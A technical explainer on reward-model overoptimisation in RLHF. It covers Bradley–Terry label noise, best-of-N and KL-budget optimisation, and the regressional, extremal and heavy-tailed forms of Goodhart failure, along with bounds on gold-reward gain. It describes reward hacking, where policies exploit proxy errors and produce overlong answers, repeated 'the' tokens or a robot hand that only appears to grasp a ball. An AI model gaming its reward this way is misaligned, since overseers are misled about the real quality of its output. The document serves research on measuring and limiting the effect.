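# How far optimising a learned reward can go: the number of preference comparisons and the noise in their labels

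## Gold reward, proxy reward and preference labels

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for improving a language model with people's judgements of its responses. Developers use it when nobody can write down a rule for a good answer but people can usually pick the better of two. They collect many such comparisons, train a reward model to predict people's choices, and then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. The reward model imitates people's judgement imperfectly. Modest optimisation for higher scores tends to improve the responses, but heavy optimisation can make them worse even as the scores keep rising. How much optimisation is useful depends on how many comparisons the reward model was trained on and how many of them were labelled wrongly.

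### From pairs of responses to a reward model

The process starts from a *reference policy*, which is the language model before optimisation. (In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, and here the actions are responses.) Developers sample two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller marks one as preferred. A *comparison* is one such pair with its label, and M is the number of comparisons used in training. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that if every rejected response is obviously bad, a model may learn only coarse distinctions from the data, and if the two responses are too alike, the labels become noisy and expensive.

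The reward model takes a prompt x and a response y and returns a number, r̂(x, y). Its training objective is the *pairwise logistic loss*. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log \sigma\big(\hat r(x,y^+) - \hat r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

All logarithms here are natural. The loss is 0.69 when the two scores tie, 0.13 when the preferred response leads by 2, and 2.13 when it trails by 2, so training pushes the preferred response's score above the rejected one's.

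The formula uses only the differences between scores for the same prompt, so adding a constant to all of them doesn't change its result. A raw score of 7.3 therefore has no meaning by itself. Experimenters usually subtract the reference policy's mean reward and divide by a standard deviation.

The loss comes from a statistical model of choice that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model each response has a true reward r, and the chance that a labeller prefers the first of two responses is

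$$\Pr(y_1 \succ y_2) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2))/\beta\big)}.$$

The constant β is the noise scale. If two responses are equally good, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The better response has a 73% chance if the reward gap is one β, and a 95% chance if it is three β. With β set to 1, minimising the pairwise logistic loss means choosing the reward function that makes the observed labels most probable.

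### Why a large model plays the human

The *gold reward* is the true quality score, which the optimiser has no access to. The *proxy reward* is the reward model's score, which the optimiser uses as its target. The gold reward is hard to measure with human labellers because each newly optimised policy produces responses that nobody has judged, and the differences between policies are often so small that estimating them takes many labels.

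Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by using a large, fixed reward model in place of people. This gold model labels the pairs, and a smaller proxy model is trained on those labels. Since the gold model can score any response without human labelling, the experimenter can track both gold and proxy reward throughout optimisation. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, used the same arrangement with a gold model of 70 billion parameters. Both papers focus on the *gold-reward gain*, which is the mean gold reward after optimisation minus the mean gold reward of the reference policy, usually in standard deviations.

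A gold model's labels are right by definition, whereas people can prefer a response that does not give them what they want. Gao and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their setup. Their example is a simulated robot hand, trained on human feedback, which only appeared to grasp a ball. Conversely, in the robotics study *Residual Reward Models* (2025), most labellers preferred the movement with the lower official reward in some pairs, because a high-scoring movement can still look clumsy to a person watching. Experiments with a gold model therefore measure what is lost in imitating a labeller from limited data, but cannot measure what is lost when the labeller is wrong.

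### Two ways to optimise, and what they cost

The simplest way to use a proxy is *best-of-N*, which draws N responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. It requires no retraining, and a larger N optimises the proxy harder. At N = 1 the result is the reference policy itself.

To compare this with other methods one needs a common measure of how far the optimised policy π has moved from the reference policy π₀. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

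$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right],$$

in units called nats. It is the average, over the optimised policy's own responses, of the log of how much more probable each has become. At 8 nats the typical factor is e⁸, or about 3,000. A *divergence budget* K is a cap on this quantity.

For best-of-N there is a conventional formula:

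$$K = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The divergence of best-of-N sampling from the reference policy can be calculated from each response's rank u under the proxy reward, which runs from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Under the reference policy u is uniform, so the highest of N independent draws has density N·u^(N−1). The divergence is the average of log N + (N−1) log u under that density. The average of log u is −1/N, so the divergence is log N − (N−1)/N. This comes to 1.40 nats for 10 samples, 5.91 for 1,000 and 8.01 for 8,192. The number of samples needed thus grows exponentially with the divergence, and adding about two nats to the divergence at 1,000 samples takes about 7,000 more.

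The calculation assumes that no two draws coincide. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is in general only an upper bound on the divergence, although many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. As N increases, the formula grows without limit, but the policy can at most return the good output every time, which puts it log 2 ≈ 0.69 nats from the reference. The error is small when each response is so improbable that the N draws rarely include repeats, which is mostly true of long free-form answers but not of one-word answers.

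*Exponential tilting* is the other method. It reweights the reference policy's responses by the exponential of their scaled proxy reward:

$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x) \propto \pi_0(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(\lambda\,\hat r(x,y)\big).$$

Suppose the reference policy gives three responses equal probability and their proxy rewards are 0, 1 and 2. With λ = 1, the probabilities become 9%, 24% and 67%, and the divergence from the reference policy is 0.27 nats. With λ = 3, the response with the highest proxy reward has a probability of 95%, and the divergence is 0.89 nats.

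Tilting has a special status because no other policy with the same divergence has a higher expected proxy reward. *Universal Bounds for Self-Normalized Kullback-Leibler Estimation* (2026) includes a proof by Lagrange multipliers. If η is the price of a nat of divergence, then at the optimum r̂(y) − η log(π(y)/π₀(y)) must be the same for every response. Solving for π gives the tilted form with λ = 1/η, and one picks λ so that the divergence exactly uses up the budget. (Notation varies here. Zhao writes β for the price and divides the reward by it, while Aouad and colleagues write β for the multiplier, which is λ above.)

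In practice, one draws a large pool of responses per prompt and computes the weights on that pool. Tilting is an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a divergence penalty, which developers commonly use to change the model itself. Actual training only approximates the tilted policy and can use divergence inefficiently. Gao and colleagues found that their reinforcement learning runs used far more divergence than best-of-N for a comparable amount of optimisation, so 8 nats of divergence does not represent the same amount of optimisation under every method.

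### The curve and its peak

As N or K increases, the proxy reward typically keeps rising, while the gold reward at first rises more slowly, then flattens, and in many cases falls. *Overoptimisation* is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports this pattern for reinforcement learning, for selection among samples, and for direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model.

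Answer length is one example of how gold reward can fall. Suppose that in the training pairs the longer answer is nearly always the better one. The reward model then learns to score longer answers higher. Mild optimisation produces somewhat longer answers, which are in fact better. Strong optimisation produces answers longer than any in the training pairs, and at those lengths the reward model still gives higher scores for extra words that no longer help.

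*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) has a worked model with so few possible outputs that every quantity can be computed exactly. One of its proxies overrates some outputs that are bad but rare under the reference policy. As the tilt toward this proxy strengthens, true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67, because good outputs gain probability first, and then falls to 0.40 as the rare bad outputs displace them. A second proxy makes its largest error on an output that is already common, and true reward falls from the start. Whether true reward rises at first therefore depends on where the proxy's errors lie.

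The height of the curve at its best point is the *peak gold-reward gain*. If Δ_M(N) is the mean gold-reward gain of best-of-N with a proxy trained on M comparisons, the peak is

$$\Delta_{\max}(M) = \max_N \Delta_M(N),$$

where N runs over the values the experimenter tried. Aouad and colleagues, for instance, went up to N = 8,192. Two features of this definition matter for reading results. Finding the peak requires the gold reward, which a developer with human labellers lacks, so the peak is the gain available to someone who knows exactly when to stop. And if gold reward is still rising at the largest N tried, the "peak" is only the last point measured, and the true one may be higher.

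### Three kinds of wrong label

In the cleanest experiments, the preferred response is always the one with the higher gold reward. Real labels contain errors, and both the kind of error and its frequency matter.

*Bradley–Terry noise* is the randomness in the choice formula above. With β = 1, the label is wrong 47% of the time for a pair with a reward gap of 0.1 and 5% of the time for a pair with a gap of 3. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) uses this form of noise to imitate human annotators, on the grounds that people more often confuse things of similar quality. The errors fall mostly on close pairs, where they do little harm, and frequent disagreement between labellers is itself a sign that a pair is probably close.

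*Uniform label flips* reverse each label with the same probability, whatever the gap. At a flip rate of 10%, the close pair and the clear pair are each mislabelled one time in ten. *Preference Elicitation for Step-Wise Explanations in Logic Puzzles* (2025) uses this rate for simulated users, on the grounds that real users constantly make mistakes, however far apart the options are. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, also includes a simulated teacher that flips labels at a fixed rate.

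The logistic loss is poorly suited to random label flips on clear pairs. Under the Bradley–Terry model with β = 1, a reward gap of 10 should produce a wrong label about once in 22,000 comparisons. With 10% flips, one label in ten is wrong, and a model can fit these errors only by shrinking its score differences. On a simulated button-pressing task in *Residual Reward Models*, standard preference learning succeeded 72% of the time with Bradley–Terry labels, 16% with 10% flips and 2% with 15% flips. The Bradley–Terry runs used a different base algorithm and shorter training than the flip runs, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of noise type. The two flip rates were tested in the same set-up and can be compared directly.

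*Systematic label error* favours the same wrong feature every time. For example, a labeller might add one point to whichever response is longer. If the shorter response is truly better by half a point, this labeller will get the pair wrong every time. Under Bradley–Terry noise, the same half-point gap gives the right label 62% of the time, so the majority of a thousand independent labels would almost certainly be right. Random flips of 10% of labels also average out. Training a reward model on more of the biased labeller's comparisons doesn't remove the length bonus and only makes the model's estimate of it more precise.

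*ABC-Align* (2026) builds such a labeller for a synthetic test by adding a fixed extra direction of adjustable strength to the true reward weights. *B-Pref* includes a short-sighted labeller that gives more weight to the end of a video clip than to its beginning. It is harder to establish how common systematic error is in real data. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) notes that preference labels often come from language models acting as judges, and if a single judge labels a whole dataset, any bias it has would affect every part of the data.

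### What a larger labelling budget buys

A developer with a fixed labelling budget needs to know how much additional comparisons would raise the peak gold reward, and how much harder one could then optimise before gold reward fell. If the peak gain grew like the square root of the number of comparisons, M, ten times as many comparisons would multiply it by 3.2. If it grew like the square root of log M, as Aouad and colleagues propose, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons would multiply it by about 1.1. In the second case, the money might be better spent on improving label quality, provided that more data would not average out the errors in the existing labels.

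## Theory: choosing the best by a noisy score

The simplest theory of best-of-N treats the gold rewards of the sampled responses, and the errors in their proxy scores, as random numbers. Their distributions determine the average gold reward of the top-scoring response. If rewards and errors are independent and normally distributed, the errors reduce the gain from choosing that response, but drawing more samples never lowers its average gold reward. The decline in gold reward under heavy optimisation must therefore have a cause that this model leaves out.

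### Selection without noise

Suppose that the score is the gold reward itself, and that across the reference policy's responses it follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The gain from best-of-N is then m_N, the expected maximum of N such draws. Cook (2022), in *Order statistics for normal distributions*, gives an exact integral for the expected value at any rank. For the top rank it is

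$$m_N = N\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\varphi(x)\,dx,$$

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative distribution function.

For large N the integral is close to √(2 log N), and a short argument proves that it cannot be larger. For any s > 0,

$$e^{s\,m_N} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{s\max_i X_i}\big] \le \sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{E}\big[e^{sX_i}\big] = N e^{s^2/2}.$$

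The first step holds because the exponential is convex, and the second replaces the largest term with the sum of all of them. Taking logarithms gives m_N ≤ (log N)/s + s/2. The right-hand side is smallest at s = √(2 log N), where it equals √(2 log N). Nobel (2023), in *Gaussian Extreme Values*, gives the same bound and notes that the draws need not be independent.

| N | Expected maximum m_N | √(2 log N) | With correction terms |
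|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 1.63 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 2.56 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 3.72 | 3.27 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 3.87 |

The plain approximation is 11% too high at 10,000 samples. The maximum typically lies near the point t that a single draw exceeds with probability 1/N. For a normal distribution that probability is about e^(−t²/2)/(t√(2π)), and the plain approximation omits the denominator. Including it lowers the estimate by (log log N + log 4π)/(2√(2 log N)). Ma and Tian (2025) use the same correction in their study of how fast the maximum approaches its limiting Gumbel distribution. The last column of the table also adds the mean of that limiting distribution, 0.577/√(2 log N). For quick calculations, *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* gives the formula (0.2069 log log N + 0.942)⁴, which is within 0.01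 of every value in the table.

Increasing the number of samples from 100 to 10,000 raises the gain by only about half. Exponential tilting does slightly better for the same divergence. Tilting a standard normal distribution by e^(λx) moves its mean to λ and produces a divergence of λ²/2 nats, so a divergence of K nats gives a gain of √(2K). Best-of-100 has a divergence of about 3.6 nats and gains 2.51, whereas tilting with the same divergence would gain 2.69.

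### Adding noise to the score

Now let the score of each response be S = R + Z, where R is the gold reward, with mean 0 and variance σ², and Z is an independent normal error with mean 0 and variance τ². The optimiser has access only to S. We want to find the expected gold reward of a response with score s.

Consider the quantity R − cS for some constant c. Its covariance with S is σ² − c(σ² + τ²), which is zero if c = σ²/(σ² + τ²). Normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so with this c the average of R − cS is zero whatever the score. It follows that

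$$\mathbb{E}[R\mid S=s] = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sigma^2+\tau^2}\,s.$$

Gao and colleagues prove a slightly more general form of this *conditional-mean identity*, in which the means need not be zero. They also show that it holds approximately for non-normal errors if they are bounded and small.

The gain from best-of-N follows directly. Scores have standard deviation √(σ² + τ²), so the winner's score averages √(σ² + τ²)·m_N. Multiplying by c gives the winner's average gold reward:

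$$\Delta(N) = \frac{\sigma^2}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}\,m_N = \rho\,\sigma\,m_N, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\tau^2}}.$$

The expected gain is σm_N, the gain from a noiseless score, multiplied by ρ, the correlation between the score and the gold reward.

With N = 100 and both variances equal to 1, the correlation between score and gold reward is 0.71, and the scores have a standard deviation of 1.41. The winner's score averages 3.55 and its gold reward 1.77. With a noiseless score, the winner's gold reward would average 2.51, and 16 samples would be enough to reach 1.77. Choosing by the noisy score is still far better than choosing at random, and only about one winner in a hundred has a gold reward below the reference policy's average.

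Developers usually measure a reward model by the share of response pairs it ranks correctly. In the Gaussian model, this accuracy is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π for random pairs and error-free labels. A score with 67% accuracy achieves 50% of the noiseless gain, 75% accuracy achieves 71%, and 86% accuracy achieves 90%. More comparisons help by raising ρ, and bounds in terms of M limit how fast it can rise.

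The gain from exponential tilting depends on the same correlation. A divergence of K nats raises the expected gold reward by ρσ√(2K). The weight e^(λ(R+Z)) is the product of e^(λR) and e^(λZ), and R and Z are independent, so tilting shifts the gold reward and the error separately, and the divergence divides between them in proportion to their variances. With equal variances, half of the divergence comes from selecting for error.

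Gao and colleagues call this loss *regressional Goodhart*, a term from David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant's 2018 classification of the causes of Goodhart's law. Goodhart's law is the adage "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

### The optimiser's curse

In the worked example, the winner's score exceeds its gold reward by 1.77 on average, even though the error has mean zero for every response taken alone. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. On average, the recommended option is worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased.

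*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their examples. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with standard deviation 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85. With ten such options it averages 1.54, as in the table above. All of this apparent value is error, since every option is worth zero.

The general proof compares the chosen option with the truly best one. The chosen option has at least as high an estimate and at most as high a true value, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large as the best option's. The best option's error averages zero, because which option is truly best doesn't depend on the estimates. The chosen option's error must therefore average zero or more.

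The option with the highest estimate can still be a good choice even if it disappoints. Smith and Winkler also considered options worth −1, 0 and 1, with the same errors as before. Choosing the highest estimate picks the best option 73% of the time, so the true value of the chosen option averages at least 0.46, compared with 0 for a random choice. Smith and Winkler first reported a disappointment of 0.22 for this case, but corrected it to 0.54 in 2007 because of an error in the simulation. The 73% figure was correct in the original.

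Errors that the responses share do less damage, because only differences in error between responses affect the choice. If a reward model overrates every response to a prompt by the same amount, the ranking stays the same.

Smith and Winkler treat each estimate as evidence and shrink it towards the value expected beforehand. In the Gaussian model this means multiplying every score by c, which removes the disappointment but leaves the winner unchanged. If the error variance differs between responses, shrinking can change the winner. Suppose gold rewards have variance 1, and one response scores 3 with error variance 1 while another scores 4 with error variance 4. The expected gold rewards are 3/2 = 1.5 and 4/5 = 0.8, so the response with the lower score is the better choice. Ben-Haim points out that the distributions needed for this calculation are hard to know.

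### When more selection lowers gold reward

In the Gaussian model the gain is ρσm_N. Since m_N rises with N, average gold reward never falls as N increases, however poor the score. Gao and colleagues also conclude, from the conditional-mean identity, that the fall in gold reward in their experiments requires either a different distribution of errors or another cause.

The claim concerns averages over many prompts. On a single prompt, gold reward can rise or fall sharply as the number of samples grows. Gao and colleagues give the example of the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 samples, the highest-scoring answer by the proxy was "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. With 100, it was an answer about a tornado, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. With 30,000, it was an answer about a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55.

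Drawing more samples shifts the winner's score upwards, so if the expected gold reward at score s, E[R | S = s], rises with s throughout, the winner's average gold reward must rise too. That average can fall only if a higher score predicts a lower gold reward over some range of high scores. Errors that grow outside the training data and errors with heavy tails both depart from the Gaussian model, and either can produce such a range.

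### Errors outside the training data

A proxy can be accurate on typical responses and badly wrong on unusual ones. *Extremal Goodhart* is the failure that results when optimisation produces these unusual responses.

A numerical version of the earlier answer-length example needs no random error. Let x be the length of an answer in standard deviations from the mean, with a standard normal distribution under the reference policy. Gold reward equals x up to x = 2 and 4 − x beyond that, while the proxy score always equals x. Best-of-N therefore picks the longest answer.

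| N | Average proxy score | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.38 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 1.61 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.46 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.76 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 0.15 |

This proxy ranks about 99.8% of random pairs from the reference policy correctly. Yet selecting with it at N = 10,000 gains almost nothing, while selecting with the noisy Gaussian score, which has 75% accuracy, gains 2.72. Accuracy on random pairs is therefore a poor guide to how a proxy performs at the top of its score range, where the selected samples come from.

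Choosing from more samples can lower the winner's gold reward even if the error outside the training data has no bias towards high or low scores. Suppose that 99% of responses have an error variance of 1, as before, and the other 1%, which are unlike anything in the training data, have an error variance of 16. Both groups have the same distribution of gold reward, and the errors average zero in both. At N = 100, the winner's gold reward averages about 1.5. At N = 10,000, it averages only about 0.6, because the scores of the unfamiliar 1% vary more and the winner almost always comes from that group. With still more samples, the winner's gold reward rises again, but slowly.

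Gao and colleagues expect extremal Goodhart to account for most of the decline in their measured gold-reward curves. They report that in other experiments, optimised policies wrote very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. This supports the explanation but does not establish it, because they did not separate the causes experimentally.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The Gaussian model also assumes that extreme errors are very rare. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every t > 0. The lognormal and Student's t distributions are heavy-tailed, while the normal distribution is light-tailed.

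How much a high score reveals about quality depends on the distribution of the error. Suppose a response's score is its gold reward, which is standard normal, plus an independent error. If the error is also standard normal, the most likely explanation for a score of 10 is a gold reward of 5 and an error of 5. If the error follows Student's t with three degrees of freedom, a gold reward near 0 with an error near 10 is about 20,000 times as likely as an even split. With this error, the expected gold reward falls from about 1.0 at a score of 3 to 0.4 at a score of 10 and 0.13 at a score of 30, so the highest scores carry almost no information about quality.

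Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a divergence budget does not protect against overoptimisation when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any target, however high, and any budget, however small, some policy within the budget has an average proxy reward above the target. If the gold reward is light-tailed, the average gold reward of such policies approaches a value no higher than the reference policy's as the budget shrinks to zero.

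The proof constructs the policy. Pick a high threshold t, and raise the probability of exceeding it to c/t for some constant c. Responses above the threshold are worth more than t each, so the average rises by roughly c or more. The cost is at most about

$$\frac{c}{t}\,\log\frac{1}{\bar F(t)},$$

where F̄(t) is the original probability of exceeding t. For a heavy-tailed distribution log(1/F̄(t)) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises.

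With a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, a small KL divergence can raise the average substantially. Values above 1,000 occur about once in a billion draws. Raising their probability to 1% lifts the average from 0 to about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the original distribution. Raising the probability of values above 100,000 to 0.01% gives the same average with a divergence of 0.0024 nats. For a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, an average of 15 would require 37.5 nats.

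The theorem shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them, so Kwa and colleagues also studied selection by a threshold, which accepts any response that scores above t. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average gold reward of accepted responses returns to the reference policy's average as t goes to infinity.

Light-tailed independent errors do not have this effect. Exponential tilting weights outputs by e^(λ(R+Z)), and because the error is independent of gold reward, its factor e^(λZ) does not change the relative weights on gold reward. Average gold reward therefore rises with λ whatever the error's exact shape. Kwa and colleagues prove that this average grows without limit as the divergence penalty goes to zero, if gold reward has no upper bound. Their result requires an optimal policy to exist at every penalty. With heavy-tailed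 errors no optimal policy exists, because the average of e^(λZ) is infinite for every positive λ.

A simulation of best-of-N used gold rewards with a standard deviation of 2 and independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, with N up to 65,536. With normal errors, gold reward rose throughout. With lognormal or Student's t errors, it rose and then began to decline at an N of about 100 to 1,000 in five of six combinations, and at a much larger N in the sixth. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its variance is infinite, the gain in gold reward stayed near zero at every N. Each result comes from 100 trials, enough to show these broad patterns but not to locate the peaks precisely.

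Kwa and colleagues also produced the effect in reinforcement learning. They treated a reward model's score as the gold reward and formed the proxy reward by adding an artificial heavy-tailed bonus based on how often "the" occurred. The training software adjusted the divergence penalty to aim for 0.5 nats. The one-billion-parameter policy still ended up producing text crowded with "the", and its proxy reward passed one billion. Capping the reward would have prevented this. Kwa and colleagues do not claim that every heavy-tailed error leads to the same result.

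### Tails of real reward models

Whether heavy tails matter in practice depends on the errors of actual reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined two open ones, a 1.4-billion-parameter model from the OpenAssistant project and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's rewards looked approximately normal on 16,000 responses from Llama 7B-chat, as did the OpenAssistant model's rewards on 30,000 sequences of random tokens. Starling's rewards on random tokens were harder to classify, but such sequences are much less like a real policy's output than the chat responses are.

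Random sampling rarely reaches the far tail, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would score very highly. The best one scored only about two points above Llama's average and was extremely improbable under Llama. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats and raise average reward by less than 0.03. The theorem describes the opposite, a large gain in reward from a small divergence, although a stronger search might find better sequences.

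These measurements are of the proxy reward, whereas the theory of light-tailed errors is about the error and requires it to be independent of gold reward. Light-tailed rewards make light-tailed errors likely, but if the errors were also independent, gold reward should not have fallen in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Kwa and colleagues think the independence assumption fails, because responses with large errors may have features that people dislike. They also allow that the OpenAI reward models used in those experiments may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

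Kwa and colleagues also show that an unbiased, light-tailed error does not guarantee unlimited gains. In their example, gold reward is standard normal, and the error has variance 4 when gold reward lies between −1 and 1 and is zero otherwise. The best responses are scored exactly, but mediocre ones with large positive errors outscore them. They put the limiting gold reward at 0, but direct calculation gives 1, because mediocre responses with gold reward near 1 need the smallest error to reach a given high score. Either way, gold reward stays bounded, whereas it would grow without limit if the errors were independent of it.

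Researchers can test these explanations directly with a gold model. Once proxy and gold scores are on a common scale, the difference between them is the error for each response. Researchers can then check how heavy-tailed the errors are and whether they depend on gold reward.

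## Theory: how much reward M comparisons can support

In the Gaussian theory of best-of-N, more comparisons help only by raising the correlation ρ between proxy and gold reward, and the theory does not relate ρ to the number of comparisons M. Aouad and colleagues work directly from the comparisons and bound the gold-reward gain of any policy that uses them, whatever its reward model. Under their *square-root-logarithmic law*, the best achievable gain grows in proportion to √(log M) if the divergence budget K is large enough.

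### The model

A hypothetical customer-service system answers every query from a fixed stock of n prewritten replies. Reply i has a gold reward Rᵢ, drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. For each query, the relevant replies form the *admissible set* A, which includes each reply with probability p, independently of the others.

The developer picks M pairs of replies and obtains a label for each. An error-free label identifies the reply with the higher gold reward. Given a query, the optimised policy then uses the labels to choose an admissible reply. The reference policy also chooses from the admissible set A, but without information about rewards, so its expected gold reward is μ. The gain Δ is the expected gold reward of the optimised policy's choice minus μ.

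The developer must choose the pairs without knowing the rewards or the admissible set, and the admissible set must be independent of both the rewards and the labels. These conditions rule out using early labels to decide which pairs to label next.

The overlap p is a simple stand-in for how well labels collected on some prompts carry over to others. At p = 1 every labelled reply is a candidate answer to every query, and at p = 0.01 only about one labelled reply in a hundred is a candidate for a given query. Aouad and colleagues describe p as stylised and not central to their analysis.

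Their Theorem 2 covers error-free labels. For every reference policy of this kind, every set of at most M pairs and every policy within the divergence budget K,

$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}.$$

In the other direction, suppose that p√(2M) is at least 4 and the stock contains at least √(2M) replies. Then for every K there are a set of pairs, a reference policy and a proxy with which the optimised policy gains at least

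$$\Delta \ge c\,\sigma\sqrt{\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}},$$

where c is a positive constant that does not depend on any of the other quantities. (A companion theorem has the same upper bound for labels with Bradley–Terry noise.)

The upper bound holds for every dataset, but the lower bound is guaranteed only for at least one well-designed dataset. The condition on p√(2M) requires at least 8/p² comparisons, which is 8 at p = 1, 80,000 at p = 0.01 and 8 million at p = 0.001.

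### The limit set by the divergence budget

The bound in K comes from an inequality that holds for any two probability distributions P and Q and any function f for which the terms are finite:

$$\mathbb{E}_P[f] \le D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) + \log \mathbb{E}_Q\big[e^{f}\big].$$

To prove it, reweight Q by e^f and normalise. The KL divergence of P from this reweighted distribution is D_KL(P‖Q) − E_P[f] + log E_Q[e^f], which is never negative.

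Let P describe the whole process under the optimised policy, including the rewards, pairs, labels, prompt and final choice J. Let Q describe the same process under the reference policy. The two processes differ only in how they choose J, so the divergence between them is the policy's own expected divergence, which is at most K. Now take f = t(R_J − μ) for some t > 0. Under Q the choice is independent of the rewards, so R_J is an ordinary normal draw and the average of e^f is e^(t²σ²/2). (If no reply is admissible, the model uses a fallback worth μ, which only lowers this average.) The inequality becomes

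$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). At K = 8 nats, the gain is therefore at most 4σ. Best-of-8,192 with a perfect score has a divergence of about 8 nats and gains 3.80σ, so the bound is close to what selection can achieve.

This part of the theorem goes back to *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015), which considered an analyst who computes many estimates from one dataset and reports whichever looks most interesting. If each estimate has a normal error with standard deviation σ, the expected error of the reported one is at most σ√(2I), where I is the *mutual information* between the analyst's choice and the estimates, a measure in nats of how much one reveals about the other. Reporting the largest of m independent estimates gives I = log m, so the bound becomes σ√(2 log m).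 In the theorem, a policy chooses among gold rewards instead of estimates, and the excess that biases the analyst's report is the policy's gain.

Russo and Zou also give an example in which the bias is far below the bound. An analyst uses the value of one estimate to decide which of the others to report. If the estimates are independent, the choice contains a lot of information about the first estimate but none about the one reported, so the bias is zero. Similarly, a policy can diverge from the reference policy for reasons unrelated to gold reward.

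Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, proved the bound for any reward that is *sub-Gaussian* under the reference policy, meaning that the average of e^(t(R−μ)) is at most e^(t²σ²/2) for every t. Under this condition, no optimisation algorithm can beat the √K rate, and only a reward with heavier tails could allow faster growth. This covers non-normal rewards, which matters because real gold scores are not normally distributed. Aouad and colleagues plotted 8,192 gold scores for each of four test prompts and found all four distributions skewed to the left, most strongly for a creative-writing prompt.

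### The limit set by the number of comparisons

The information in the labels gives only a very weak bound. M yes-or-no labels carry at most M log 2 nats, so for 300,000 comparisons the bound σ√(2I) is 645σ. Counting the responses that appear in the comparisons gives a far lower limit.

M pairs contain at most 2M different responses. Since rewards are independent, the labels reveal nothing about a response outside these pairs, and its expected reward remains μ. A policy can therefore gain only by choosing responses that are both labelled and admissible. Its gain is at most the average of

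$$Z = \max\big(0,\ \text{the largest } R_i-\mu \text{ among labelled, admissible responses}\big),$$

which is what someone who could see the exact gold reward of every labelled response would gain.

The rest follows the argument for the expected maximum of N normal draws. For any t > 0,

$$e^{t\,\mathbb{E}[Z]} \le \mathbb{E}\big[e^{tZ}\big] \le 1 + 2pM\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2} \le (1+2pM)\,e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}.$$

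The middle step replaces the maximum by a sum over all labelled responses, each of which is admissible with probability p. Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2},$$

and the best t gives σ√(2 log(1+2pM)). Both limits hold at once, so the smaller one applies.

The logarithm arises because the policy chooses a single response. More comparisons let it choose from a larger set, but the best of a larger sample from a normal distribution is only slightly better than the best of a smaller one.

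### A dataset that supports this growth

For the lower bound, Aouad and colleagues take a small set of m = ⌊√(2M)⌋ responses and compare every pair once, which uses m(m−1)/2 comparisons, at most M. With 300,000 comparisons, m is 774. The labels then give the full ranking of these responses, and the policy picks the highest-ranked admissible one.

If the budget K is too small for that, the policy picks the best of a random subset of ⌊e^K⌋ admissible responses from the ranked set, or the best of all of them if there are fewer. Suppose the reference policy chooses uniformly from the admissible responses in the ranked set. Choosing uniformly within a random subset then reproduces the reference policy exactly. For a given subset of s responses, choosing the best instead of a random one has a divergence of log s, and averaging over the possible subsets can only reduce this. A budget of 3 nats thus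 allows the best of 20, which gains 1.87σ, while the upper bound is 2.45σ.

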